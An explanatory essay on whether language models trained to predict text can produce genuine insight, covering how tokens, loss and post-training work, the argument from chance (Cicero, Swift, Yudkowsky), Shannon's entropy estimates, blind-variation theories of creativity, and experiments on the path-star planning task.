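# Can text prediction produce good intellectual work, or does reasoning need dedicated modules?

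## What text prediction, reasoning modules and insight mean

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks. Developers first train the network to predict how existing documents continue, and people have argued for years about how much intellectual work a system that starts this way can do. The critics' refrain was "glorified autocomplete", according to The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024). They argue that a machine that continues text can imitate good ideas but will find a new one only by luck, so anyone who wants dependable reasoning has to build it from parts that people can check. The other side points to fluent, general-purpose models that have made real discoveries.

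Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, is among the best-known advocates of engineered parts, and IBM is backing the same approach. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, disagrees. Scientific American quoted him as saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, has called hybrids of neural networks and engineered parts "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Someone can reject engineered parts without believing that text prediction is enough, and LeCun, for example, has also persistently criticized language models.

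### From text to probabilities

Language models read and write in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The usual method for choosing tokens, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the toy example of the string "abcababc". Its most common pair, "ab", is replaced by a new symbol, "d", which shortens the string to "dcddc". Merging "dc" into "e" then gives "ede". On real text, the procedure produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two freely downloadable Chinese models, gives a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

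The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers (61 in the larger DeepSeek model). Within each layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each position, and a smaller neural network then transforms each position separately. This design is called a transformer. After the last layer, the network produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

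Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and, for simplicity, only the tokens Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne could follow. If their scores are 2, 1 and 0, raising e to each score gives about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

To write, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. In this example, it would pick Canberra about two times in three and Sydney about one time in four. Developers can also have the software always take the most probable token, or draw only from the few most probable. Drawing only from the top two excludes Melbourne and raises Canberra's probability to 0.73. The software never deletes a token, but later tokens can correct earlier ones.

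The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This is an identity of probability theory that holds for any distribution over texts. So producing text one token at a time does not by itself rule out any kind of text, including a correct proof of a new theorem. The hard part is computing the right probability at each step.

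### What pretraining minimises

Pretraining is the first stage of training, and it adjusts the network's weights (the numbers inside it that training can change, written θ) to lower a quantity called the loss. The loss is the average, over all positions in the training text, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{-\log p_\theta(x_1)-\log p_\theta(x_2\mid x_1)-\dots-\log p_\theta(x_T\mid x_1,\dots,x_{T-1})}{T}$$

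The loss on a token is higher when the model gave that token a lower probability. With the probabilities above, the loss on this one token is 0.41 if the document continues with Canberra, 1.41 if with Sydney and 2.41 if with Melbourne.

An untrained model might give each of the three tokens a probability of one third, for a loss of 1.10 whichever comes next. Calculus shows that the loss falls fastest when the true token's score rises in proportion to one minus its probability and every other score falls in proportion to its own probability. If the true token is Canberra, one full step moves the scores from 0, 0 and 0 to 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. Canberra's probability rises from 0.33 to 0.58, and the loss on that token halves to 0.55. A real network's scores can't be adjusted separately, so the training program changes all the weights slightly at once, in the direction that would move the scores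 this way, and repeats this throughout the training text. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for its larger model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a figure of more than 10 trillion tokens for that model.

Pretraining trains a model to match what people write, mistakes included. If seven of every ten documents containing the phrase about Australia continue with Canberra, two with Sydney and one with Melbourne, the average loss is lowest, at about 0.80, when the model gives them probabilities of exactly 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A model that put 0.98 on Canberra and 0.01 on each of the others would be a better guide to geography, but its loss would be about 1.40, worse than the untrained model's. Baptista and colleagues derive the general result that, if the network is flexible enough, the weights that minimise the loss reproduce the true conditional probabilities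 of the text. Those probabilities depend on all the preceding text, so a network that can distinguish a page of an atlas from a careless forum post can give Canberra a probability of nearly 1 in the atlas and a lower one in the forum.

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues documents, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Before ChatGPT, people who wanted something from a language model typically had to write an opening, such as "Once upon a time", and let the model continue it.

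### Why leading models are no longer pure predictors

Developers of today's leading models train them further after pretraining. They usually start with fine-tuning, which means minimising the same loss on a much smaller set of chosen examples. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so the aim is no longer to match what people write. The scores may come from human ratings, another model or an automatic check. If the automatic check tests correctness, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Baptista and colleagues note that pretraining and fine-tuning need only stored text, while reinforcement learning needs text that the model itself has generated, which is both a practical and a conceptual difference.

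The shift reached the public in 2022 with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings, and it has gone much further since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's reasoning models as "trained to reason through reinforcement learning". Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" after pretraining. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for domains such as mathematics and coding, each with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and afterwards trained a single model to imitate them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents a family of fully open models. Its developers used a similar method for the largest model, but merged the specialists' weights directly.

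Some language models now train partly on text written by other models. The K2-Horizon developers used about 10 trillion synthetic (machine-written) tokens in pretraining. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated training data for GPT-6 Astra, but doesn't break the data down by stage of training. A model that learns to predict the output of reward-trained models will pick up some of what they learned from rewards, though its own loss is still the plain next-token loss. Among the strongest models, it is now hard to find one trained only to predict human text, which makes it harder to attribute their successes or failures to prediction.

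### Reasoning, checking and insight

Reasoning models typically write out some working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) illustrates this with a request for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model first tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, and then tries 3 and 7, which satisfy both conditions. Throughout, it is still generating one token at a time from the prompt and its own previous tokens. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) likewise explains in *What Is Reasoning* that the working is ordinary text, and that the surrounding software uses special marker tokens to separate it from the answer.

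A *reasoning module* is a part of a system, inside or outside the network, whose specific function is to infer, plan or check. Examples include a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations and a planner that works out a sequence of moves before a robot makes the first one. Engineers may design such a part, or training may form one inside the network without anyone intending it. A chain of thought is not a module in this sense, because the same network produces it using the same loop as all its other output.

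Many current models contain small networks called "experts", but the name alone doesn't make them reasoning modules. Each layer of the larger DeepSeek model has 384 routed experts, six of which run for any given token. Nobody assigns any of them to logic, and in the first three layers the choice of experts depends only on which token it is.

A *verifier* is anything that judges whether an output is correct, such as a program, another model or a person. Some verifiers are far more trustworthy than others. Among the strictest are *proof assistants*, programs such as Lean that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. If a proof assistant accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, though it may not have been worth proving.

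*Insight* here means an idea that is correct, new to its audience and useful for solving a problem. For example, one can add the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives fifty pairs that each sum to 101. This is an insight for a child who has never seen it, but not for a mathematician. For a claim of discovery, the audience is the whole field. *Apparent insight* reads like insight but fails at least one of the three conditions. Its key lemma may be false, it may restate an old idea in new words, or it may be true but not help solve the problem. Readers often cannot tell the difference from the prose, which causes a good part of the dispute.

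### Three things "generic" can mean

Much of the rest comes from the word "generic", which can mean any of three things when people ask whether a generic model can reason.

A *generic objective* means that the model was trained only to predict the next token. A *generic network* has no part designed for logic. Most large models meet this condition. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) observes that the basic transformer design has stayed remarkably consistent across them. A *generic system* works without an outside checker or solver. A system can have some of these properties without having all of them, as the table shows. The last row of the table covers *neurosymbolic systems*, which join a neural network to rule-based components such as solvers or planners.

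| | Generic objective | Generic network | Generic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model trained on rewards | No | Usually | Yes in use, though a checker may have supplied the rewards |
| Model attached to a proof checker | Depends on the model; now usually no | Usually | No |
| Neurosymbolic system | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | No |

The bottom two rows overlap because a proof checker is itself a rule-based component. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), Marcus counts AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, as neurosymbolic. He also counts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because a hand-written control program surrounds the model, with an if-then structure of 486 branch points nested 12 levels deep. By that standard, many AI products in daily use are not generic systems. Someone looking only at the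 network inside Claude Code could cite the same product as a success for generic models without contradicting Marcus.

If a reward-trained model finds a proof without outside help, it did not need a separate solver, but the result does not show that prediction alone would have been enough. If a model succeeds only with a proof assistant attached, the assistant may have contributed to the idea or may only have rejected bad attempts. To judge whether text prediction can produce good intellectual work, we therefore have to ask what the training objective, the network, the written working, the repeated attempts, the rewards and the outside checkers each add to the chance of real insight, and which of them a system could do without.

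## The argument that insight cannot come about by chance

Many critics of text prediction start from the odds against a good idea. Laid out in steps, their argument runs:

1. Good ideas make up a tiny part of all possible texts.
2. A process that nothing steers towards that part will almost never hit it.
3. Pretraining steers a model towards what people write, not towards what is true.
4. So a text predictor will reach a good idea only by luck, and anyone who wants reliable insight has to design it in.

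People who accept the argument's conclusion have a reason to build modular systems like the one the AI company Conjecture has proposed. The argument's claims about odds hold up well, but its conclusion is much weaker because it depends on luck and design being the only ways to produce anything.

### From thrown letters to lookup tables

The argument appears in Cicero's dialogue *On the Nature of the Gods* (45 BC), where a Stoic named Balbus attacks the view that the world arose from chance collisions of atoms. He says that anyone who believes this might as well believe that countless copies of the 21 letters of the alphabet, thrown on the ground, could spell out the *Annals* of Ennius, a Roman epic. He doubts that chance could produce even a single line. The arithmetic supports his doubt, because there are 21⁴⁰ possible lines of 40 letters, or roughly 10⁵³, and someone who had thrown the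 letters a billion times a second since the beginning of the universe would have made fewer than 10²⁷ throws.

In *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), Jonathan Swift used the idea to make fun of scholars. A professor at the academy of Lagado has built a large frame of wooden blocks that carry all the words of his language. His pupils turn the handles, read the new rows of words and write down any three or four that could form part of a sentence. The professor means to assemble these scraps into a complete body of all the arts and sciences. The machine is ridiculous even though it has a crude statistical model of language and a crude verifier, which Cicero's letters lack. The professor has matched the proportions of nouns, verbs and particles to those in real books, and the pupils throw away the nonsense.

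Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for his warnings about the dangers of AI, gives a modern version in *Artificial Addition* (2007). He imagines a world in which people add by an evolved instinct and don't know how they do it. Their pocket calculators hold a giant table of sums that experts type in by hand. The table only covers numbers from zero to one hundred, so entering "two hundred plus two hundred" produces an error message. Many philosophers there insist that the machines only simulate addition, and the best experts think a calculator that adds as well as a twelve-year-old is at least a hundred years away.

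People in this world propose many ways to get a machine to add, but none of them tries to find out what addition is. Some want to store more facts. Others want a machine that learns the relations between numbers as children do, by observing sets of apples, or one that understands ordinary language and can collect sums from the Web. Still others put their faith in simulated evolution, emergence, faster computers or brain scans. One bystander recommends neural networks, since people can train them to do things without knowing how the networks do them.

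An addition table for the whole numbers from 0 to 100 needs 10,201 entries and still doesn't include 101 plus 1. The method children learn at school needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length.

Yudkowsky writes that the calculators are tape recorders that play back knowledge generated outside the system, by a process they do not contain. He argues that the researchers are looking for clever ways around their own ignorance when they should be removing it. He compares them to someone shooting blindfolded at a distant target, who keeps pointing out that nobody can prove the next shot will miss. He concludes that "until you know your idea will work, it won't", because researchers without enough information have no hope of hitting "a small target in a vast answer space".

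Yudkowsky's example from real AI research is about burglar alarms. An alarm makes a burglary more likely, but news of a small earthquake nearby makes it less likely again. Researchers once had dozens of awkward logics for handling this sort of inference. The computer scientist Judea Pearl then solved the problem by working out how to represent such cases as networks of probabilities. Yudkowsky argues that no amount of patching the old logics would have led to this solution.

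The blindfolded shooter in the essay stands for a researcher, and the vast answer space is the set of possible designs for a thinking machine. Cicero's claim is different because it concerns the machine's output. A language model that works at all counts against the claim about researchers, provided its makers did not understand intelligence when they built it. To answer the charge that it is a tape recorder, the model would have to produce knowledge that nobody had put into it.

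### How small the target is

We can put numbers on the first two steps. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a typist picks each character at random from 27 symbols (the 26 letters and a space), each character carries log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. A random string of 1,000 characters therefore carries about 4,750 bits, so there are about 10¹⁴³¹ such strings.

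English uses very few of them. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated how few in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He showed a person the beginning of an unfamiliar passage and asked them to guess the next character, over and over. In one passage of 129 characters, the person guessed 89 correctly at the first attempt. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations are possible. In another experiment, the person kept guessing until each character was right. Of 102 characters, 79 took one guess and only eight took more than five.

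Shannon then turned the guesses into bits. Suppose you replace every character by the number of guesses it took. The list is mostly ones, but no information has gone missing, because an exact double of the guesser could rebuild the passage from it. The information per character in the original therefore can't exceed the information per number in the list. If $q_i$ is the share of characters that took $i$ guesses (with $q_{28}=0$), the information per character, $H$, lies between two bounds:

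$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(q_i-q_{i+1})\log_2 i\;\le\; H\;\le\;-\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i\log_2 q_i$$

The upper bound holds for any guesser, but Shannon proved the lower bound only for a perfect one. Rough calculations persuaded him that it also held for people. When the guesser could see the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100, and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Shannon summarized this as on the order of one bit per letter.

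At one bit per character, 1,000 characters of English carry about 1,000 bits, so there are roughly 10³⁰¹ such passages. Only about one random string in 10¹¹³⁰ reads like English. Shannon's lower bound gives about 10¹⁸¹ passages and his upper bound about 10³⁹¹, but a random typist has no realistic chance of producing one in either case. Allowing for different wordings of the same idea doesn't help much. If 100 words in a passage each had one acceptable synonym, the passage would have about 10³⁰ versions, a negligible share of the 10¹⁴³¹ possible strings.

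But a good text predictor doesn't type at random, so Cicero's random letters are the wrong comparison for it. If it draws its text from something close to the true probabilities of English, those probabilities already account for about 3,750 of the 4,750 bits.

But those 3,750 bits measure how closely a text resembles English, not whether it is true. They cover spelling, grammar, stock phrases and common subjects. In the sentence about the capital of Australia, Canberra has a probability of 0.67 and Sydney 0.24. Canberra therefore takes 0.59 bits and Sydney 2.03, so the true and false sentences differ by 1.44 bits. Where most writers believe something false, the true sentence will take more bits. Shannon's guessers also generally did a little worse on scientific work than on ordinary literary English, so a low number of bits per character is no sign of scientific merit.

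The part of the search that matters for insight is what remains once the text reads well. Suppose that one in 2ᵏ of the answers a model might plausibly write to an open problem contains a correct solution, counting all wordings. One success would then take about a million attempts on average if k is 20, and about 10¹⁸ if k is 60. We can't get k from Shannon's figures, because it depends on the problem and on what the model has learned. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested a way to measure how much luck a proof needs. For a particular discovery, that is far more useful to know than how unlikely a monkey would be to type it.

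### A connection to the truth

In *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008), Yudkowsky argued more generally that any mind that arrives at true beliefs must somewhere be doing something at least vaguely Bayesian. Bayesian reasoning means shifting belief towards whichever hypotheses made the observed evidence more likely. He compared arriving at true beliefs by luck, without any evidence, to a violation of the second law of thermodynamics, which is possible but too improbable to wait for.

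For example, suppose a prize is in one of eight boxes. Someone with no information about where it is will pick the right box one time in eight, whatever method they use. To be right every time, they need log₂ 8, or three, bits of information from something connected with the prize's position, such as truthful answers to three well-chosen yes-or-no questions or a note from someone who has looked inside the boxes. Unreliable information can help too, since a yes-or-no answer that is wrong one time in ten still carries about half a bit.

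A language model is in the position of the person with the note. Its training text is connected to the world because many of the people who wrote it had looked at the world, measured things and corrected each other. Critics are right that the loss rewards only a match with the text, but a process can be optimized for something other than truth and still pick up a good deal of information about what is true. They therefore go too far when they say that a text predictor has no connection to truth. The connection depends on the people who wrote the text, and it is weaker where they were wrong or never looked.

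In the comments on *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, one reader observed that Bayesian structure is necessary for finding truth but does not guarantee it. Others noted that a reasoner with bad enough starting assumptions can process good evidence and still reach false conclusions. Another objection was that a brain might have accurate beliefs it never inferred from anything, because natural selection eliminated animals with worse beliefs.

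Another commenter replied that natural selection itself has the form of Bayesian inference. Suppose two variants of a gene each make up half of a population, and carriers of one leave three times as many offspring as carriers of the other. In the next generation, that variant makes up three quarters. Suppose likewise that two hypotheses each start with a probability of one half, and one makes the evidence three times as likely as the other does. Bayes's rule raises its probability to three quarters too. In both cases, you multiply each share by a weight and divide by the total.

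This parallel makes it harder to use Yudkowsky's requirement as an argument for engineered reasoning, because evolution meets the requirement without a designer or foresight.

### Between chance and design

Cicero's letters can illustrate how selection changes the odds. Suppose that after each throw somebody keeps every correct letter in place and throws only the others again. The line of 40 letters will then be finished after about 90 throws on average, whereas the odds of getting it in a single throw are one in 10⁵³. Chance still supplies every letter, but a partly correct throw now contributes to the result.

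But the person fixing the letters has to know Ennius, so in this example the checker had the knowledge from the start. The method also depends on credit for partial success. If that person can say only whether the entire line is right, we are back to 10⁵³. Cumulative selection works where a half-finished solution is recognisably better than nothing. An eye that detects only light and shadow is useful to an animal, but half a proof may or may not be useful to a mathematician, and often nobody can tell until the other half exists.

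Pretraining is a further alternative. The training program calculates which way to move the weights, rather than making random changes and keeping the ones that help, so it isn't selection in this sense. It gives partial credit for the prediction of every token in the training text. The initial weights are random and nobody designs the final ones, so neither "luck" nor "design" is a good description of how the network came about.

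Some theorists would deny that learning from examples is a separate option. The psychologist Gary Cziko, in *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, a chapter of his book *Without Miracles* (1995), distinguishes three explanations for how thought comes to fit the world: providence (including inborn knowledge), instruction and selection. He argues that instruction can't explain the fit. A father who corrects his child with "That's not a bird, it's a butterfly!" has not said what makes it a butterfly. The difference could be the colour, the interest in flowers or the time of day, so the child has to guess and test the guess on other animals.

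Cziko is right that examples alone never determine a rule. This is also true of a network, since many settings of its weights would fit the training text. But that doesn't mean the guesses must be blind, because training adjusts the weights using errors on actual examples, and the network's structure makes some rules easier to learn than others.

The best-known account of thought as selection comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who proposed in 1960 that creative thinking depends on *blind variation and selective retention*. People produce candidate ideas without knowing which will work, test them, and keep the ones that do. Cziko illustrates this with a puzzle from the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler. A rectangle is drawn inside a circle, with one corner at the circle's centre and the opposite corner on the circle, and the task is to find the length of the diagonal that joins the other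 two corners. The answer is obvious once you draw the second diagonal. It runs from the centre to the circle, so it is a radius, and because a rectangle's diagonals are equal, the first diagonal is the same length. Köhler wondered what makes anyone draw that line before they can know what it will show. Cziko answers that the brain tries different ways of seeing the figure until it recognises one that works. Knowledge of geometry limits the attempts, but people still can't tell in advance which one will succeed.

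"Blind" here does not mean random. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, stresses that Campbell never required randomness, and lists systematic search through a grid among the methods that qualify. Simonton is the theory's chief defender, and he studied under a student of Campbell's. He describes an idea by three numbers between 0 and 1: *p*, the initial probability of thinking of it; *u*, how useful it turns out to be; and *v*, how much the thinker knew about its usefulness beforehand. He then defines its creativity, *c*, and its "sightedness", *s*, as

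$$c=(1-p)\,u\,(1-v),\qquad s=p\,u\,v$$

An idea is blind to the extent that *v* is low. When someone solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula, *p*, *u* and *v* all equal 1, so the solution is perfectly sighted and not creative. An improbable idea (*p* = 0.1) that began as an informed hunch (*v* = 0.5) and proved very useful (*u* = 0.9) scores about 0.4 for creativity. When James Watson was fitting together the four bases inside the DNA double helix, he knew that one of four combinations had to work. In Simonton's terms he was nearly blind, since *v* was about 0.25 for each combination, but he needed at most four trials.

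This is almost the reverse of Yudkowsky's rule that an idea won't work until you know it will. For Simonton, an idea that you already know will work isn't much of a discovery. Watson's case suggests how both can be partly right. Nobody could find the double helix by trying every arrangement of atoms, and it took a great deal of knowledge to narrow the options to four. The last step was still trial and error. A language model that samples its answers could work similarly, with training to narrow the options and chance to pick among them, if something then recognises the right one.

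Campbell's theory supports this picture less than it may appear to, because its critics have a strong case. In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, Simonton (2013) attributes the long deadlock over the theory to both sides' failure to define creativity and blindness. His own formula for creativity contains the factor (1 − *v*), so a highly creative idea has to be blind by definition. He concedes that the theory can now look like a tautology, though he argues that it makes testable predictions. But defining creative ideas as blind cannot settle whether blind search produces insight.

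Gabora (2013) objects more concretely, using Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. Natural selection acts on a generation of organisms that compete under the same conditions. Picasso made his sketches one after another, and each changed the standards by which he judged the next, so in her view he could not have been selecting among competing variants. This is a serious problem for the comparison with Darwin, but less of one for plain trial and error, in which people often learn from one attempt what to look for in the next. The philosopher Christophe Heintz thinks Campbell's wider project of explaining how science evolves is still worthwhile, but criticises him for assuming that blind variation and selective retention drive that evolution.

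The most common objection is that experts' guesses aren't blind. Campbell's followers answer that whatever guides a guess is itself the result of earlier trial and error. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, which takes Campbell's side, argues that people tackling a practical problem have expectations about what will work because they remember earlier successes and failures. Campbell called such retained knowledge a "vicarious selector", according to the Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopedia of systems theory. For example, a chess player who rejects a move after imagining the reply uses knowledge, rather than a lost game, to rule it out.

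The claim that all knowledge goes back to blind trials is empirical, and Campbell's supporters have treated it that way. Cziko's *Universal Selection Theory*, a later chapter of *Without Miracles*, explains that they proposed it in opposition to the view that minds acquire knowledge by passively absorbing associations, and suggests looking for processes that generate knowledge without selection. Pretraining looks like a good candidate. If pretraining does generate knowledge this way, Campbell was wrong about the scope of his theory, but that doesn't support the argument from chance, because learning and selection both produce results that nobody designed.

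### Where the arithmetic parable breaks

By 2023, developers had done more or less what the bystanders in Yudkowsky's parable recommended. They had taken neural networks, trained them on text from the Web and given them far more computing power, without first working out what intelligence is. *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023), an admiring reply to *Artificial Addition*, asks how such a sensible essay could have pointed so firmly in the wrong direction. (LLMs are large language models.)

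The reply begins with the reasons the parable was convincing. Language is an indirect way to learn mathematical facts. Knowing many facts that obey a rule is not the same as knowing the rule, and extracting the rule takes induction, a separate ability that someone would have to build in. It would be easier to work out the rule yourself and program it. Addition is also much simpler than language, so a person who can't build a machine that adds can't credibly promise one that talks.

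All of this is true of addition. *The world where LLMs are possible* argues that the parable fails when addition stands in for intelligence as a whole. Language and induction are not parts of arithmetic, so learning them in order to do arithmetic is a long detour. But they are parts of intelligence, as arithmetic is, so a system that learns them is already acquiring some of the intelligence it is meant to reach. The writing it learns from also contains most of what our civilisation knows, including its rules for reasoning well.

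According to the reply, Yudkowsky may have made this mistake because he thought that intelligence has a simple core, expressible in the mathematics of Bayesian reasoning, and that abilities such as language would follow from it. If that were true, it would have been sensible to find the core first, and the comparison with addition would have been apt. The success of language models is evidence against this view but, as noted in the reply, doesn't disprove it, because a simple core could exist even though developers found another way to produce such abilities.

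This diagnosis answers the claim about researchers well, since they hit the target while still blindfolded, or at least without understanding what they had hit. It is less decisive about the tape recorder. The reply's evidence is good performance on a wide range of tasks, which could in principle come from storing and recombining an enormous amount of human work. In the parable, the difference between a table and the carrying rule shows up at 101 plus 1, outside the range of the stored facts. A language model, too, is best tested on cases that its training text doesn't already cover.

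Yudkowsky now accepts that people can build powerful AI without understanding it. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares write that attempts to understand intelligence ran into years of dead ends, and that the recent progress came from finding ways to "grow" AIs instead. They still expect a science of intelligence to be possible, and they cite Deep Blue, IBM's hand-coded chess computer, as a system whose principles people understand completely. They allow that ChatGPT may have no short and complete description. They now object to grown systems on safety grounds, and think it would be an extremely bad idea to scale something like ChatGPT up to superintelligence.

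That is a reason to want parts that people can inspect, but it no longer depends on how unlikely a good idea is to arise by chance. One of their own examples counts against the argument from chance. What Yudkowsky and Soares call evolution's "blind search through genomes" produced brains that could chip handaxes, and more or less the same genes later gave people brains that invented nuclear reactors. Nothing in our ancestors' environment rewarded reactor design, so selection for one set of tasks had produced abilities that carried over to very different ones. Whether training on next-token prediction does the same depends on what a network has to work out to predict text well.

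## What learning to predict text forces a model to learn

Some text is hard to predict without understanding its subject. A reader who can follow a proof will predict its last line better than one who only knows how mathematicians write, and a reader who understands chemistry has a better chance of predicting the results of an experiment. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described text as the shadow of the processes that caused it. In his view, a model that learns to predict text is learning to predict those processes, even though training scores it only on the next token.

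### Prediction can be harder than writing

In 2023, Yudkowsky developed this idea to argue that a system trained on human writing could become more capable than the writers, which some people had assumed was impossible. He pointed out that language models are trained to predict people, which can be much harder than imitating them. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list picked 83 and 97 and multiplied them to get 8,051. A model processes the line from left to right, so it has to find the factors from 8,051 alone.

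We can calculate how much the ability to factor lowers a model's loss. There are 21 two-digit primes. If the list-maker draws two different ones at random, a model that ignores the product can do no better than give each prime a probability of 1/21, for a loss of 3.04 on the first factor. A model that can factor narrows the choice to two primes, for a loss of 0.69. The second factor is easy even for a model that can't factor, because it only has to divide 8,051 by 83 to get 97.

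Yudkowsky's other examples are less artificial. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in the laboratory, which the paper's author may have been unable to foresee. An essayist may spend hours on a paragraph, while a network gets one pass through its layers for each token. People also make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake someone will make requires a good model of that person. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who can portray a man's mistakes without being prone to them herself.

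This refutes the idea that the quality of human writing sets a ceiling on what a model can learn. Yudkowsky's critics mostly granted that, but objected that a hard task does not guarantee a capable solver. Some people spend years trying to predict lottery numbers, and the difficulty of the task is no evidence that they do it well. A network has limited weights and limited computation per token, so it will tend to learn whatever lowers the loss most for the least use of them. If one token in a million is the first factor in such a list, learning to factor lowers the average loss by about 0.000002, which is less than the gain from learning almost any fact about English grammar. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to refute the idea of a ceiling, and that he had said from the start that GPT would not factor large numbers.

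The same pressure should affect what models get right. Hardy and Griffiths, with colleagues, hypothesised in 2024 that a language model's accuracy depends on how probable the task, the input and the correct output are in internet text. If so, a model will do worse on a rare task than on a common one of equal difficulty. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that human brains predict their next sense data in much the same way as a model predicts tokens. So the fact that a system is a predictor doesn't show whether it can or will do a given task.

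### How a network can miss the one decision that matters

Critics, including LeCun, often argue that a text predictor's errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of getting each token wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 87%. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, reply that this is a problem with how a model generates text, not with how it learns. The model may still have learned a good plan, and software that detects errors and backtracks could correct them. The two researchers worry more that next-token training might prevent a model from learning the plan at all, and they designed a puzzle to show this.

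The puzzle is a *path-star graph*, in which several separate paths lead out from one central node. Say the centre is node 12 and the three paths are:

- 12 → 31 → 7 → 58
- 12 → 44 → 90 → 23
- 12 → 5 → 66 → 81

The model receives the nine links in shuffled order, followed by the start (12) and the goal (23). It has to output 12, 44, 90, 23. A person can solve this by working backwards. The only link into 23 comes from 90, and the only link into 90 comes from 44.

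During training, the model predicts each node given the true earlier nodes. This standard practice, called teacher-forcing, is what the loss formula for pretraining describes. To predict 23, the model can take the previous node, 90, find the link that starts there and copy its other end. It can get 90 from 44 in the same way. Neither step requires the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

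Copying doesn't help with 44, because three links leave node 12, but little of the loss depends on choosing the right one. With 100 possible node names, a network that guesses uniformly has a loss of 4.61 on each of the three nodes, or 13.8 in total. Copying reduces the loss on the last two nodes to zero, and choosing at random among the three neighbours of node 12 reduces the loss on the first to 1.10, so the network can remove 92% of the total loss without any planning.

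The remaining 1.10 is hard to remove because the network has to chain several backward look-ups correctly before its first guess beats chance. If it could use any of ten operations at each of four steps, only one of the 10,000 combinations might work. The other 9,999, even those with some steps right, would leave the guess at chance. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under stated assumptions, that the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps. Predicting the later nodes could have given the network partial credit for finding the path, but it has already learned to predict them by copying.

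Experiments support this. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and a different kind of network called Mamba on 200,000 graphs. The networks fitted the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape their accuracy was about one divided by the number of paths, the same as random guessing. When the researchers gave them a randomly chosen neighbour of the centre as the first step, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

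Two changes to the training helped. Networks trained to write the path backwards, from goal to start, learned the task because each step was then a simple look-up. When dummy tokens replaced the true earlier nodes, leaving the networks nothing to copy, some solved the easier graphs, but most could not fit even the training data. The networks could therefore represent a solution, but the original training did not lead them to learn it.

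### How far the failure reaches

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure but disputed how much of it next-token training causes. Much of the difficulty comes from shuffling the links. When Frydenlund kept each path's links together and put the question before the graph, a transformer with ordinary next-token training learned the task in all 11 runs at every size tested, from two paths to five, but it never learned the task with shuffled links. A network that read the graph in both directions sometimes learned the shuffled version under teacher-forcing, in at most five of 11 runs, when the training data repeated each graph with different goals.

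Frydenlund therefore doubts that the problem extends far beyond tasks where a model must rebuild a graph from shuffled links. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect it does, and give the example of a novelist who has to decide on a backstory before writing the conflict it will later resolve. A model could learn to write plausible resolutions from the preceding chapters without learning to plan the backstory, and would then produce contrived endings. They present this as a conjecture, and the star graph task doesn't measure how well models write novels.

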